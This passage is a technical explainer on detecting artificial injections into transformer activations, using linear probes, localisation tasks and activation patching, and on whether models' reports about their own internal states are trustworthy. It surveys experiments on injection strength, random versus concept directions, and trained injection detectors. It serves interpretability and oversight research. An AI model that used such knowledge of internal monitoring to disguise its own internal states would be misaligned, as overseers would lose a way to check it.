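# How reliably linear probes and localisation methods detect changes in transformer activations

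## What is changed, what is measured and what counts as detection

Activations are the numbers a language model computes to get from an input text to the next word. Anyone who can run a model on their own machines can change these numbers during the computation without changing the text. They can then try to detect the change by applying a separately trained classifier to the activations, asking the model, or tracing the change through the model's parts. Because the researcher made the change, they know what it is, where it is and how large it is. Researchers rarely know this about what a network computes by itself. These experiments are relevant to whether a model's statements about its own workings can be trusted at all.

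The method combines two techniques with different origins, linear probes and deliberate changes to a model's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier, or probe, to each layer of image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers, which take readings at many points without disturbing what they measure. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error on held-out images fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. Researchers later applied probes to language models, and Belinkov (2021) reviewed the method critically in *Probing Classifiers*. The deliberate changes came later. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added vectors for known concepts to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models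 and asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the thought and named it in about 20% of trials. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, then applied both a probe and a question to the same trials.

### From text to logits

A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model whose makers publish the weights from every stage of training, each vector has 5,120 entries and the stack has 64 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back, so at any depth a token's vector is the sum of its starting vector and everything the layers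 have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that whatever enters the stream stays there until a later layer removes it. This also applies to a vector added from outside the model.

Each layer has two parts. One is a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which treats every token by itself. The other is attention, a set of "heads" that work in parallel and move information between tokens. For token $t$, a head adds

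$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, x_s$$

to the residual stream, where $x_s$ is the vector of token $s$, the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ fix what the head copies and how it writes it, and the weights $A_{t,s}$ sum to one. A weight is large when a "query" computed from token $t$ matches a "key" computed from token $s$.

Attention is the only way information moves from one token to another, and in these models it moves only forwards. A change at token 40 therefore leaves tokens 1 to 39 exactly as they were, and it reaches token 200 only if attention heads carry it there. Rubin and colleagues checked this by preventing later tokens from attending to the altered sentence in all layers after the injection. The difference between altered and unaltered runs at those tokens fell to exactly zero. They ran only two trials per target sentence and random seed, but a few trials are enough when the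 difference is exactly zero.

In the arrangement that Elhage and colleagues describe, each layer first applies layer normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size, so the layer's output depends on the vector's direction and not its length. Adding a large vector therefore also shrinks the original content. If the added vector is four times as long as the original and at right angles to it, the sum is about 4.1 times as long as the original, and rescaling leaves the original content at roughly a quarter of its former size. This is a rule of thumb, because model families differ in where they place the rescaling.

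After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final token's vector into logits, one score for each possible next token. Researchers can take an answer from these scores before the model produces any text, for example by comparing the logits of the digits 1 to 9.

### The injection

The change itself is one addition:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, r\, v$$

Here $h$ is the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and token, $v$ is a unit vector that gives the direction, $r$ is the length (norm) of a typical activation at that layer, and $\alpha$ is the relative strength. The added vector has length $\alpha r$, so it is as long as a typical activation when $\alpha = 1$ and four times as long when $\alpha = 4$. To alter a whole sentence, the researcher adds the same vector at each of its tokens. The added vector is then the only difference between the injected run and a clean run on the same text.

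Papers differ in how they set $r$. Rubin and colleagues use the median norm of the sentence tokens in a clean run. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, use the norm of the token they alter. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, give an absolute coefficient instead of $r$, and the same coefficient can perturb one model strongly and another only slightly.

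The direction $v$ is often a concept vector. In Lindsey's recipe, the model receives the prompt "Tell me about {word}" and the researcher records the activation $h(c)$ at the last token before the reply. The same prompt with 100 unrelated baseline words gives an average, and the concept vector is the difference:

$$d_c = h(c) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} h(b), \qquad v = \frac{d_c}{\lVert d_c \rVert}$$

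The subtraction removes what all these prompts have in common, such as the form of the request, and should leave what is particular to the word. But Lindsey warns that the resulting vector may carry other meanings for the model besides the intended one. The usual comparison is with a random vector of the same length.

### One altered sentence, seen three ways

The prompt in Rubin and colleagues' test opens with a warning that one or more sentences may be altered in the model's internal processing, not in their wording. Nine numbered sentences follow. If the altered sentence is the fourth, "Rain falls on the roof.", the injection is applied to the tokens of those five words but not to the label "SENTENCE 4:". The prompt ends with a question about which sentence was altered and stops where the answer needs a digit. Random guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time.

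A linear probe takes the residual-stream vector $x$ at that last token, at some layer after the injection, and computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wx + b)$, which gives nine probabilities, one per sentence. If the probe works, it gives sentence 4 the highest probability. The researchers fit $W$ and $b$ on trials where they know the altered sentence, keep the model's weights frozen, and score the probe on other trials.

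The model's own answer is the digit with the highest logit at the same token, and the correct answer is again 4. The comparison is slightly uneven, because each probe was trained on 288 labelled trials and the model gets no worked examples.

Asking for a sentence number tests localisation. The model must name a sentence even when nobody has changed any of them, so a localisation score alone cannot measure false alarms. Yes/no detection can, provided that the experiment includes clean runs: the false-positive rate is the share of them in which the model reports a change. Zou and colleagues combine localisation and detection by offering ten positions and the answer "none". Identification requires the model to name the concept the researcher injected. Hahami and colleagues avoid it because a vector for "volcanoes" directly raises the logits of words about volcanoes, so a model can name the concept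 without detecting the injection.

Component tracing asks how the change got from the fourth sentence to the last token. The usual tool is activation patching. The researcher runs the prompt twice, once clean and once with the injection, copies the output of a single attention head from the clean run into the injected one, and lets the remaining layers compute as normal. If the model now answers "4" less often, that head was helping to carry the signal. Over many trials, Zou and colleagues score each head $h$ by the loss in accuracy,

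$$\Delta_h = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{injected}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{patched}(h)}$$

In their own task, with ten single tokens in place of nine sentences, most heads score close to zero and a few stand out.

| Method | Where it looks | Result if sentence 4 carries the injection | Level to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Residual stream at the last token, after the injection layer | "4" | 11.1% |
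| Yes/no detection | The model's answer, from logits or generated text | "yes" (and "no" on a clean run) | 50% if half the runs are clean |
| Localisation | Logits of the digits 1 to 9 | "4" | 11.1% |
| Identification | The model's answer, from logits or generated text | The injected concept | Depends on the number of candidates |
| Component tracing | Outputs of single heads in paired runs | Heads whose replacement makes "4" less frequent | The effect of randomly chosen heads |

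### Four claims that are easy to run together

"The model detects the change" can mean that the change is decodable from the activations, that it affects later computation, that the model uses it to answer, or that the model represents its own state, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

A probe measures decodability. If it identifies the right sentence more often than chance on held-out trials, the activations contain information about the location. Belinkov points out that the probe is trained separately from the model and that the probing experiment ignores the model's original task, so a good score shows a correlation but not whether the model uses the information in its predictions. Even an untrained network can produce features that a probe can use. Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8% to 2% through the early layers of a small digit-recognition network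 with random weights. A poor score does not show that the information is absent, because a linear probe can only detect what a weighted sum can separate. Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph of a lion printed as raw hexadecimal code, which contains all the information in the picture but would not help a person recognise the lion in time.

An effect on later computation is easier to establish, since this only requires subtracting the clean activations from the injected ones and checking for a difference. It is also a weak claim, because almost any sizeable addition to the residual stream will change something downstream. Decoding an injection does not always show even that it affected later computation. A probe applied to the altered tokens could succeed merely because the injected vector is still present in the residual stream. Probing the last token, which received no injection,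 avoids this problem. But a real effect may be unrelated to the question the model is asked. Hahami and colleagues found that injections which pushed Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, towards "yes" when asked about an injected thought pushed it just as far towards "yes" when asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

If the model uses the change, its answer must track which sentence was altered while the text stays fixed, giving 4 for the fourth sentence and 7 for the seventh. A probe can decode the change even when the model's answers do not track it. Rubin and colleagues tested OLMo 3 32B at successive stages of training with one fixed setting ($\alpha = 4$, injection at layer 0, readout at layer 24). After 8.4 billion training tokens, the probe reached 98.3% accuracy while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1%. In the finished base model, the figures were 99.1%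 and 89.6%. The finished model therefore uses some trace of the injection, but the paper states that its comparison cannot show whether the model uses the features that the probe found. Patching tests this more directly by altering the activations suspected of carrying the information and measuring the effect on the answer.

The claim that the model represents its own state is much stronger. It requires something inside the model to represent the fact that its processing has been altered, and the answer to come from that representation. High accuracy cannot establish this. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), which uses a stricter, two-condition definition of introspection, gives the hypothetical example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a norm passes a threshold. The rule could detect interventions reliably without monitoring the model's internal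 state as such. Similarly, in the nine-sentence task, an attention head would answer correctly every time if it attended to whichever sentence has an unusual vector and copied the number beside it.

### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey defines a model as showing introspective awareness if it describes some aspect of its internal state and the description meets four criteria, which draw on several of these distinctions.

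- *Accuracy.* The description must be true. Models often fail here, for instance by claiming knowledge they lack or by misdescribing how they did a calculation.
- *Grounding.* The description must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may only be repeating a phrase from its training.
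- *Internality.* The influence must not run through the model's own earlier output. A model that an injection has made obsessive about some topic may remark on the obsession after a few sentences, but any reader of those sentences could do the same.
- *Metacognitive representation.* The description must come from an internal representation of the state, and not be the state put straight into words. Lindsey's example is a model that researchers ask for its thoughts while they stimulate neurons that drive it to say "love". It may well begin "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and then give in to the impulse. Nothing in it need have registered the impulse before the word came out.

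The nine-sentence test does well on the first three criteria because the researchers know the right answer, can move the injection without changing the text, and score a single token with no earlier output for the model to consult. The fourth is harder to meet, and Lindsey concedes that the Claude experiments do not demonstrate it directly. The indirect evidence Lindsey offers is that the model must take a step beyond voicing the concept to answer whether it notices anything unexpected.

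Zou and colleagues use component tracing to argue something similar. When they reset one group of heads to their clean values, models answer "none" much more often, even when other heads still supply the location. This suggests that the report does not directly translate the injected signal. They accept anomaly detection as a possible first stage of introspection. Singh and colleagues hold that a general sensitivity to irregularity is no evidence that a model monitors its hidden states. The two groups could therefore agree on every accuracy figure and still disagree about whether the model had introspected.

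## Choosing the size and direction of the injected change

Before testing any detection method, a researcher has to choose the length and direction of the injected vector. There may be nothing to detect if the vector is too short. If it is too long, the model may no longer be able to process the sentence, and we can then learn little from a correct answer about the injection. Two vectors of the same length but different directions can disturb a model by very different amounts, which makes it hard to interpret the most common control in these experiments, a random vector of the same length.

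### Absolute and relative strength

Hahami and colleagues define strength in absolute terms, while Zou and colleagues and Rubin and colleagues define it in relative terms. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to report injections. They computed each concept vector by subtracting averages, then multiplied it by 0.5 to 16 without first normalising its length. A strength of 4 therefore means something different under each convention.

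An absolute coefficient is a problem because the norm of the residual stream depends heavily on the model and the layer. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, a blog post, reports average growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL, which compounds to roughly a factor of eight over its 48 layers. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports total growth of 4.3 times in GPT-2 small, 1.5 times in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 times in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed. Norms also differ between models at the same depth. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compared three model families at five layers and found norms 4.8 to 20.1 times larger in GPT-J and Pythia than in Llama.

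*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) explains that the residual stream's norm tends to grow because each layer adds to the stream, which makes it harder for later layers to change its direction unless training gives them larger weights. An injection with a fixed coefficient also becomes smaller relative to the stream as the norm grows. Hahami and colleagues used the same coefficients at every layer, and localisation fell to chance or below from layer 11 onwards. Some of that fall may come from the injection's shrinking relative size rather than from depth itself. This is probably not the whole explanation, because their coefficients went up to 20, enough to offset a fourfold growth in the norm for an injection that worked at 5. Their yes/no experiment stopped at 5, so the effect of relative size is harder to rule out there.

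Converting a coefficient takes one measurement. Hahami and colleagues' best localisation result, 88% with ten sentences, used a coefficient of 5 at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. Rubin and colleagues ran 40 neutral sentences through the same model and found a median norm of 2.464 at that layer's output, so

$$\alpha = \frac{5}{2.464} \approx 2.03.$$

The injected vector was about twice as long as a typical activation. By the same conversion, the weakest coefficient in that experiment (2) corresponds to 0.81 times the length of a typical activation, and the strongest (20) to 8.1 times. Rubin and colleagues call their comparison approximate because the calibration text differs and equal relative strength does not guarantee equal disruption.

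Relative strength can understate how disruptive an injection is. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that the norm is fairly stable across inputs in seven models, but also noted that a few of a vector's thousands of entries can be enormous and nearly constant. These entries can account for most of the typical norm $r$ while contributing little to the variation between inputs. In such a model, a random vector of length $r$ spreads across all the entries, so an injection at $\alpha = 1$ may be far larger in the remaining entries than anything the model normally produces there.

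### What the injection does to the original activation

Suppose that the original activation $h$ has length $r$ and that the unit vector $v$ is at right angles to it. The altered activation is $h' = h + \alpha r v$, and Pythagoras gives its length:

$$\lVert h' \rVert = \sqrt{r^2 + \alpha^2 r^2} = r\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$$

The cosine between the altered and the original activation measures how far the vector has turned. Because $h \cdot v = 0$,

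$$\cos(h', h) = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert} = \frac{r^2}{r \cdot r\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}.$$

The factor by which the vector lengthens is thus the inverse of the cosine.

| Relative strength α | Length compared with the original | Cosine with the original | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 14° |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 27° |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 45° |
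| 2 | 2.24 | 0.45 | 63° |
| 4 | 4.12 | 0.24 | 76° |
| 8 | 8.06 | 0.12 | 83° |

Most of the turning happens while the injected change is small. Increasing its size from 0 to 1 turns the vector by 45 degrees, and increasing it from 4 to 8 adds only about 7 degrees.

Right angles are a safe assumption for random directions. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed one is typically about $1/\sqrt{5120}$, or 0.014. A concept vector comes from the model's own activations and need not be so neutral. If its cosine with $h$ is $c$, the result becomes

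$$\cos(h', h) = \frac{1+\alpha c}{\sqrt{1 + 2\alpha c + \alpha^2}}.$$

At $\alpha = 4$, adding a concept vector with $c = 0.2$ gives an activation whose cosine with the original is 0.42. Adding a vector of the same length with $c = -0.2$ gives a cosine of 0.05, so the result is almost orthogonal to the original.

In most current models the next layer works on a normalised copy of this vector, while the stream itself carries on unscaled, as *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) sets out in equations. The common version of the operation, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its length and multiplies it by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of entries (learned weights then rescale each entry). Applied to the altered activation, it gives

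$$\sqrt d\,\frac{h'}{\lVert h' \rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}\left(\sqrt d\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}\right) + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}\,\sqrt d\, v .$$

The first bracket is what the layer would have received in a clean run. At $\alpha = 4$, it arrives at 24% of its usual size, and the injected direction arrives at 97% of the full length. The copy the layer reads has its normal length again, but the stream itself remains 4.12 times its usual length. The later layers' outputs have roughly their usual size, so they change the stream's direction less than they otherwise would. In GPT2-XL, the stream ordinarily takes about 32 layers to grow by a factor of 4.12.

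Length is therefore a confound in two ways. First, a detector that reads the altered token could succeed just because one activation is four times longer than its neighbours, regardless of what was added. Rubin and colleagues tested for something like this further downstream, in networks with random weights, by trying to predict the altered sentence from the norm alone at later tokens without an injection. Accuracy stayed near chance even at high strengths, where the full probe succeeded, so that probe must have been using direction. Second, giving two injections the same length does not equalise how much of the original activation survives or how strongly later layers respond to what replaces it.

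### Finding the upper limit

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, used random changes instead of choosing a direction. In some trials they applied dropout, which developers use to regularise networks during training. It sets each entry of a vector to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the surviving entries by $1/(1-p)$. In other trials they added Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ to each entry. They applied both to the outputs of attention and of the MLP in every layer, at every token of one sentence. Neither change has a meaning that could influence the answer, as a vector for "volcanoes" can.

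The researchers tested eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo, Qwen and Seed families. In the localisation task, a model read two sentences, A and B, and had to say which one the researchers had perturbed. Each experiment had at least 1,000 trials. Without a perturbation, accuracy was generally at chance (50%). Once $p$ or $\sigma$ was high enough, every model reached about 80% accuracy or more, and most reached 100%.

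A model could get this score without detecting anything if the perturbation made it choose the perturbed sentence whatever the question. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore perturbed one of two sentences on different topics and asked an easy comprehension question, such as which sentence was about animals. The perturbed sentence was the right answer in half of the trials, so a model that always chose it would score 50%. All eight models started with perfect accuracy, which fell only when the perturbation became strong. For the later experiments, the researchers set the upper limit at the highest strength before accuracy fell below 95%, and the lower limit at the highest strength that had no effect on localisation. The lower limit was below the upper limit in every model, so each has a range of strengths in which it can locate the change and still answer the comprehension question.

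For noise, whose strength is absolute, the upper limit runs from $\sigma = 0.004$ in Mistral Small 24B to 0.27 in Seed-OSS 36B, a ratio of almost 70. For dropout, it runs only from $p = 0.46$ to 0.86. Dropout scales with the activations, and the change it makes has a typical length of $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ times the vector it acts on, or 0.9 to 2.5 times at these limits. The models' tolerances are therefore fairly similar when the disturbance is relative, even though they differ greatly for noise. A researcher who injects concept vectors could use the same test, and choose $\alpha$ by what the model can still understand instead of by where it gives the best localisation score.

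In a second experiment, the researchers showed each model a single sentence and asked whether a perturbation had been applied. On clean sentences, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the upper limits, most models did so at least 66% of the time under dropout and 95.9% under noise, although Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B did less well. To check for a general drift towards "yes", the researchers kept the perturbations and changed the question. When the right answer was "no" (is the sentence in French?), no model said "yes" more than 17.1% of the time, and six of the eight stayed at or below 6.4%. When the question had no knowable answer, such as whether a coin had landed on heads, the answers reflected each model's prior. Hahami and colleagues had a worse result with concept vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, which is also one of the weaker models here, because the shift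 towards "yes" was the same for every question.

A yes/no test and a forced choice can give opposite results for the same model. OLMo 3.1 32B localises the change with high accuracy but rarely says that anything happened. Its training stages suggest why. The base model answers the yes/no question at chance but chooses between two sentences almost perfectly. Training on human preferences then makes the model say "no" more often when a question has no clear answer, including the coin question. Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that this stage made the model less likely to say "yes" without making it less sensitive to the change.

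The remaining control tests whether models could find a perturbed sentence through ordinary language modelling, because it looks like improbable text. Fornasiere and colleagues used prompts with two copies of a sentence, A and B, and compared the probability that the model assigned to B's tokens with and without a perturbation of B. In most models the perturbed copy was more probable, whereas this explanation requires it to be less probable. They also found that a perturbed B was not less probable than the first copy A, though this was to be expected because B repeats a sentence the model has just read. The control rules out anomaly detection based on the probability of the words, but not another form they suggest, in which models track how far an activation lies from the usual range for its layer and token.

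The models then had to identify which perturbation had been applied, dropout or noise. Only Qwen3 32B and Qwen3.8 27B improved steadily as each perturbation got stronger. Even so, Qwen3 32B answered "dropout" almost regardless of the perturbation. At the highest strengths, it was right on 99.0% of dropout trials but only 14.5% of noise trials, an average of 57%. When the labels were changed to "masking" and "jitter", this bias largely disappeared and the model identified noise correctly 86.7% of the time. None of 50 pairs of unrelated labels produced the same pattern, which makes a chance association between noise and one of the words less likely. Most of the other models could learn the distinction from labelled examples in the prompt.

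### Are random directions harder to detect?

The Fornasiere results make random disturbances look easy to locate, but Zou and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In their task, with ten single tokens and the option "none", they replaced each concept vector with a random vector of the same length and ran 180,000 trials per model. Models named the right token in 0.84% of trials for Qwen3 4B, 6.71% for Llama 3.1 8B and 0% for Gemma 3 12B. With concept vectors and the same digit labels, the figures were 48.3%, 71.6% and 84.2%. The random vectors also didn't make the models more likely to report any change. Qwen named some position in 3.37% of injected trials and 3.33% of clean ones, Llama in 24.9% and 30.0%, and Gemma in 4.59% and 6.67%. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against a generic anomaly detector, which should respond to any sufficiently large deviation.

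Rubin and colleagues found a much smaller gap between concept vectors and random directions. When they injected at layer 6 of the OLMo 3 32B base model with $\alpha = 4$, the model picked the right sentence out of nine in 42.8% of trials with concept vectors and 32.6% with random directions. Chance was 11.1%. Their probe scored 86.1% and 80.2%, respectively. The gap is unlikely to be large at their best setting, injection at layer 0, either. The model's accuracy there was 89.6% over an equal mix of both kinds, so it must have been right on at least 79% of the random trials, even if it got every concept trial right.

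| Experiment | Where the change was made | Answer format | Result for random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | One token, one layer | Ten positions or "none" | 0% to 6.7% |
| Rubin and colleagues | Whole sentence, one layer | Nine sentences, forced choice | 32.6% at layer 6, at least 79% at layer 0 |
| Fornasiere and colleagues | Whole sentence, all layers | Two sentences, forced choice | About 80% to 100% at sufficient strength |

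The three experiments differ in several ways at once, and some of the differences explain more than others.

The "none" option probably matters a great deal. It lets a model with a weak signal avoid naming a position, and Zou and colleagues' prompt instructs the model to do so when it detects no modification. In a forced choice, the same weak signal is enough to determine the answer. In Fornasiere and colleagues' task, OLMo 3.1 fell below chance at low strengths because it answered "neither", although that was not one of the options.

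Zou and colleagues' results also show signs of a suppressed signal. They injected every random direction at all ten positions. If an injection had no influence on the answer, a model would give the same answer each time, and one in ten of its position reports would be right by chance. Instead, 27% of Llama's position reports were right (6.71 out of 24.9), as were 25% of Qwen's. Gemma named a position in more than 8,000 trials, so about 800 of its reports should have been right by chance, yet its accuracy rounds to zero. Random injections seem to push its answer away from the altered token. So the answers depended on where the injection was, even though the total rate of reports stayed near the clean level. The clean rates are rough, since they rest on 30 prompts per model, and Qwen's 3.33% is a single prompt.

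Tuning also favoured the concept vectors. Zou and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 8 at every layer and kept the combination that localised concept vectors best, which was $\alpha = 3$ at layer 3 for Qwen, 6 at layer 0 for Llama and 5 at layer 0 for Gemma. They then tested random directions only at those settings. Rubin and colleagues chose their setting on a mixture of concept vectors and random directions, where accuracy rose from 37.7% at layer 6 to 89.6% at layer 0. Random directions may have a different best strength in Zou and colleagues' task. The choice of layer is less likely to have put random directions at a disadvantage, because two of the three models already received the injection at layer 0.

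Zou and colleagues also selected their concepts for how well the models localised them. They screened the English words in each model's vocabulary, kept the 3,000 that the model localised best on a small test, then kept the best 300 of those and used 100 of them as the test set. Comparing these concepts with unscreened random directions overstates the advantage of concept vectors in general. Rubin and colleagues drew from a fixed list of 19 concepts without screening, which may be part of why their gap is only ten points. However, screening cannot explain Gemma's average of zero over 600 random directions, because that average means there were no good ones to select.

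The length of the altered text may contribute, but the evidence is indirect. Fornasiere and colleagues found that most models still reached 90% accuracy with a three-token sentence and that accuracy levelled off at about 15 tokens, but they did not test single tokens. The derivation above suggests why one token might be harder. A large random vector shrinks the original content to a fraction of its size, and a whole faded sentence may stand out more than a single faded word in a list of unrelated words. Even if this guess is wrong, the single-token case needs its own test.

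Changing every layer does not seem necessary. Rubin and colleagues changed only one, and Fornasiere and colleagues found slightly better localisation when they perturbed the first third of the layers than when they perturbed all of them, although a third is still ten layers or more. The noise Fornasiere and colleagues used was also not especially large. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 entries per vector, noise at the upper limit of $\sigma = 0.010$ adds a vector of length 0.64 each time. Ignoring how the layers transform earlier noise, six such additions in the first three layers have a combined length of about 1.6, which is a relative strength of 0.6 using the norm Rubin and colleagues measured. Zou and colleagues injected at ten times that strength in the same model.

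The direction of the injected vector still matters. A random vector has almost no component along any direction that a model has learned to use. In Llama, even at $\alpha = 6$, it typically contributes less than a tenth of a normal activation's length along any one of them. A concept vector comes from the model's own activations and is more likely to lie where later layers respond, which fits Zou and colleagues' findings about the attention heads that carry the report. Concept vectors therefore probably have an advantage at equal length, and the ten points in Rubin and colleagues' comparison are a more plausible indication of its size in a forced choice than the 48 to 84 points in Zou and colleagues'. The other two experiments contradict the claim that models respond *only* to concept directions. Scoring Zou and colleagues' random trials on the ten position logits alone, ignoring "none",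 and repeating them with a strength tuned on random directions would be a direct check that takes little work.

### Detectors trained on concept vectors

Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models to detect whether a concept vector had been added at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the layers, and to name the concept. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2% of trials. None of the models gave a false positive on the 125 clean inputs. In Gemma 2 9B, detection rose from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2, where a strength of 1 is the concept vector's natural length, not the length of a typical activation.

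They also tested random vectors with the same length as the concept vectors. Gemma 2 9B denied an injection in 94% of these trials. This result doesn't support Zou and colleagues, because one eighth of the training examples were random vectors of this kind labelled "no injection", so the model had learned to ignore them. Its denials were also false, strictly speaking, since the researchers had added something to its activations. A researcher who wants to detect any alteration should label random vectors as positives.

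A more informative test kept the concept vector's length fixed and varied how it was computed. Detection increased with the cosine similarity between the new vector and the original, which was a difference between mean activations.

| How the vector was computed | Cosine with the training vector | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
| Difference of geometric medians | 0.94 | 96% |
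| Weights of a logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Weights of a ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The model missed nearly all of the injected principal components, even though they come from the activations for the concept, have the same norm as the training vectors, and are not the random noise it had been trained to reject. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that the model learned to detect a family of directions rather than anomalies in general. An ideal linear detector depends on direction in the same way, so this need not be peculiar to language models. Because of this dependence, a high detection rate on held-out concepts is weak evidence that a model will detect injections made by another method.

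Inside the model, the vector's direction also mattered, not just its length. The researchers fitted a linear map with an offset to predict how the layers after the injection transform a concept vector. When they inserted the predicted vector directly near the end of the network, the probability of a report was 0.503, almost the same as with a normal injection (0.502). Random noise of matched length gave 0.309 and the raw concept vector gave 0.326, both below the probability in a clean run.

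The training reduced Gemma 2 9B's score on grade-school mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%. Learning to detect injected vectors also did not help the models resist them. When the researchers injected vectors that favoured a particular wrong answer to a factual question, all five models tested gave that answer more often after the training than before, by 4 to 25 percentage points.

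## Training a linear probe and checking what its accuracy shows

A linear probe can do the same job as the detectors that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained, but it does not change the model's weights, so it cannot damage the model the way their training damaged Gemma 2 9B's arithmetic. It also needs little data. Rubin and colleagues fitted each of their probes on fewer than 400 labelled runs. The score is harder to interpret, because a large injection is so easy to decode that a score near 100% may be unremarkable, and a score near chance can have causes other than missing information.

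### From labelled runs to a score

The researcher first collects runs with known labels and stores the residual-stream vector at the readout. To compare training stages, Rubin and colleagues built 40 passages of nine sentences for each of three random seeds. They ran every passage nine times, injecting a vector into a different sentence each time, giving 360 runs per seed. Half the passages received a concept vector and half a random direction. Each passage kept the same vector in all nine runs, so only the injection's location varied within a passage.

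This design makes all nine labels equally common. When some labels are rarer, the researcher can give them more weight and report balanced accuracy, which is the average of each class's accuracy. Ferrara (2026) did this in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* with probes for injected emotions. The probes separated "pain" from "sadness" with 98% to 100% balanced accuracy, although the models almost never named the pain.

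The next step is to standardise the features. For each entry of the vector, the researcher subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, using the training runs only. Otherwise the few enormous entries that some models have would dominate the fit. The probe itself is a regularised logistic regression. In the usual notation, it minimises

$$-\sum_i \log p_{y_i}(x_i) + \frac{1}{2C}\lVert W \rVert^2,$$

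where $p_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of run $i$. The second term penalises large weights, and a smaller $C$ makes the penalty stronger. Rubin and colleagues used $C = 0.5$.

The penalty matters because the probe has about 46,000 weights (nine classes times 5,120 entries) but only 288 training runs. With so many more entries than runs, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of the training data perfectly, even a random one. The probe's score is therefore informative only on held-out runs, and only if those runs differ from the training runs in the right ways.

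A random split would put runs with the same text and the same vector in both the training and test sets. Rubin and colleagues therefore divided the passages into five folds, keeping all nine runs of each passage together, and trained on four folds and tested on the fifth. Ferrara similarly held out whole tasks. But grouping by passage still lets individual sentences appear in both sets. Rubin and colleagues drew their sentences from a pool of 100, so about 95% of the sentences in a test passage should also appear in the training passages. The 19 concepts recur too, whereas the random directions are always new, which could explain part of the probe's small advantage on concept vectors in the layer-6 test. In a second experiment, they used separate sentence pools for training and testing and drew new directions, which is a better test of whether a probe generalises.

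Grouping also affects the error bars. Nine runs of one passage are not independent, so a standard error that treats all 360 runs as separate observations would be too small.

### The best linear detector of a known shift

Fonseca Rivera and Africa derive the best possible detector under a simple statistical model. Suppose that the activation $x$ at the readout follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ in clean runs, and that an injection adds $\alpha v$ to it, where $v$ is a unit vector. In this derivation, $\alpha$ is the absolute length of the shift and not the relative strength. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two cases is

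$$\log\frac{p(x \mid \text{injected})}{p(x \mid \text{clean})} = \alpha\, v^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) - \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v .$$

By a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false-positive rate catches more injections than one that sets a threshold on this ratio. The activation enters it only through

$$s = v^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

which is a weighted sum of the entries of $x$ plus a constant. The best detector is therefore linear, and logistic regression has exactly the right form to learn it. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which clean activations already vary a lot. Standardising the features does part of this work in advance, entry by entry.

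Write $\delta = v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$. The score $s$ has variance $\delta$ in both cases, with mean 0 in clean runs and $\alpha\delta$ in injected ones. The separation between the two, in standard deviations, is

$$d' = \frac{\alpha\delta}{\sqrt{\delta}} = \alpha\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}.$$

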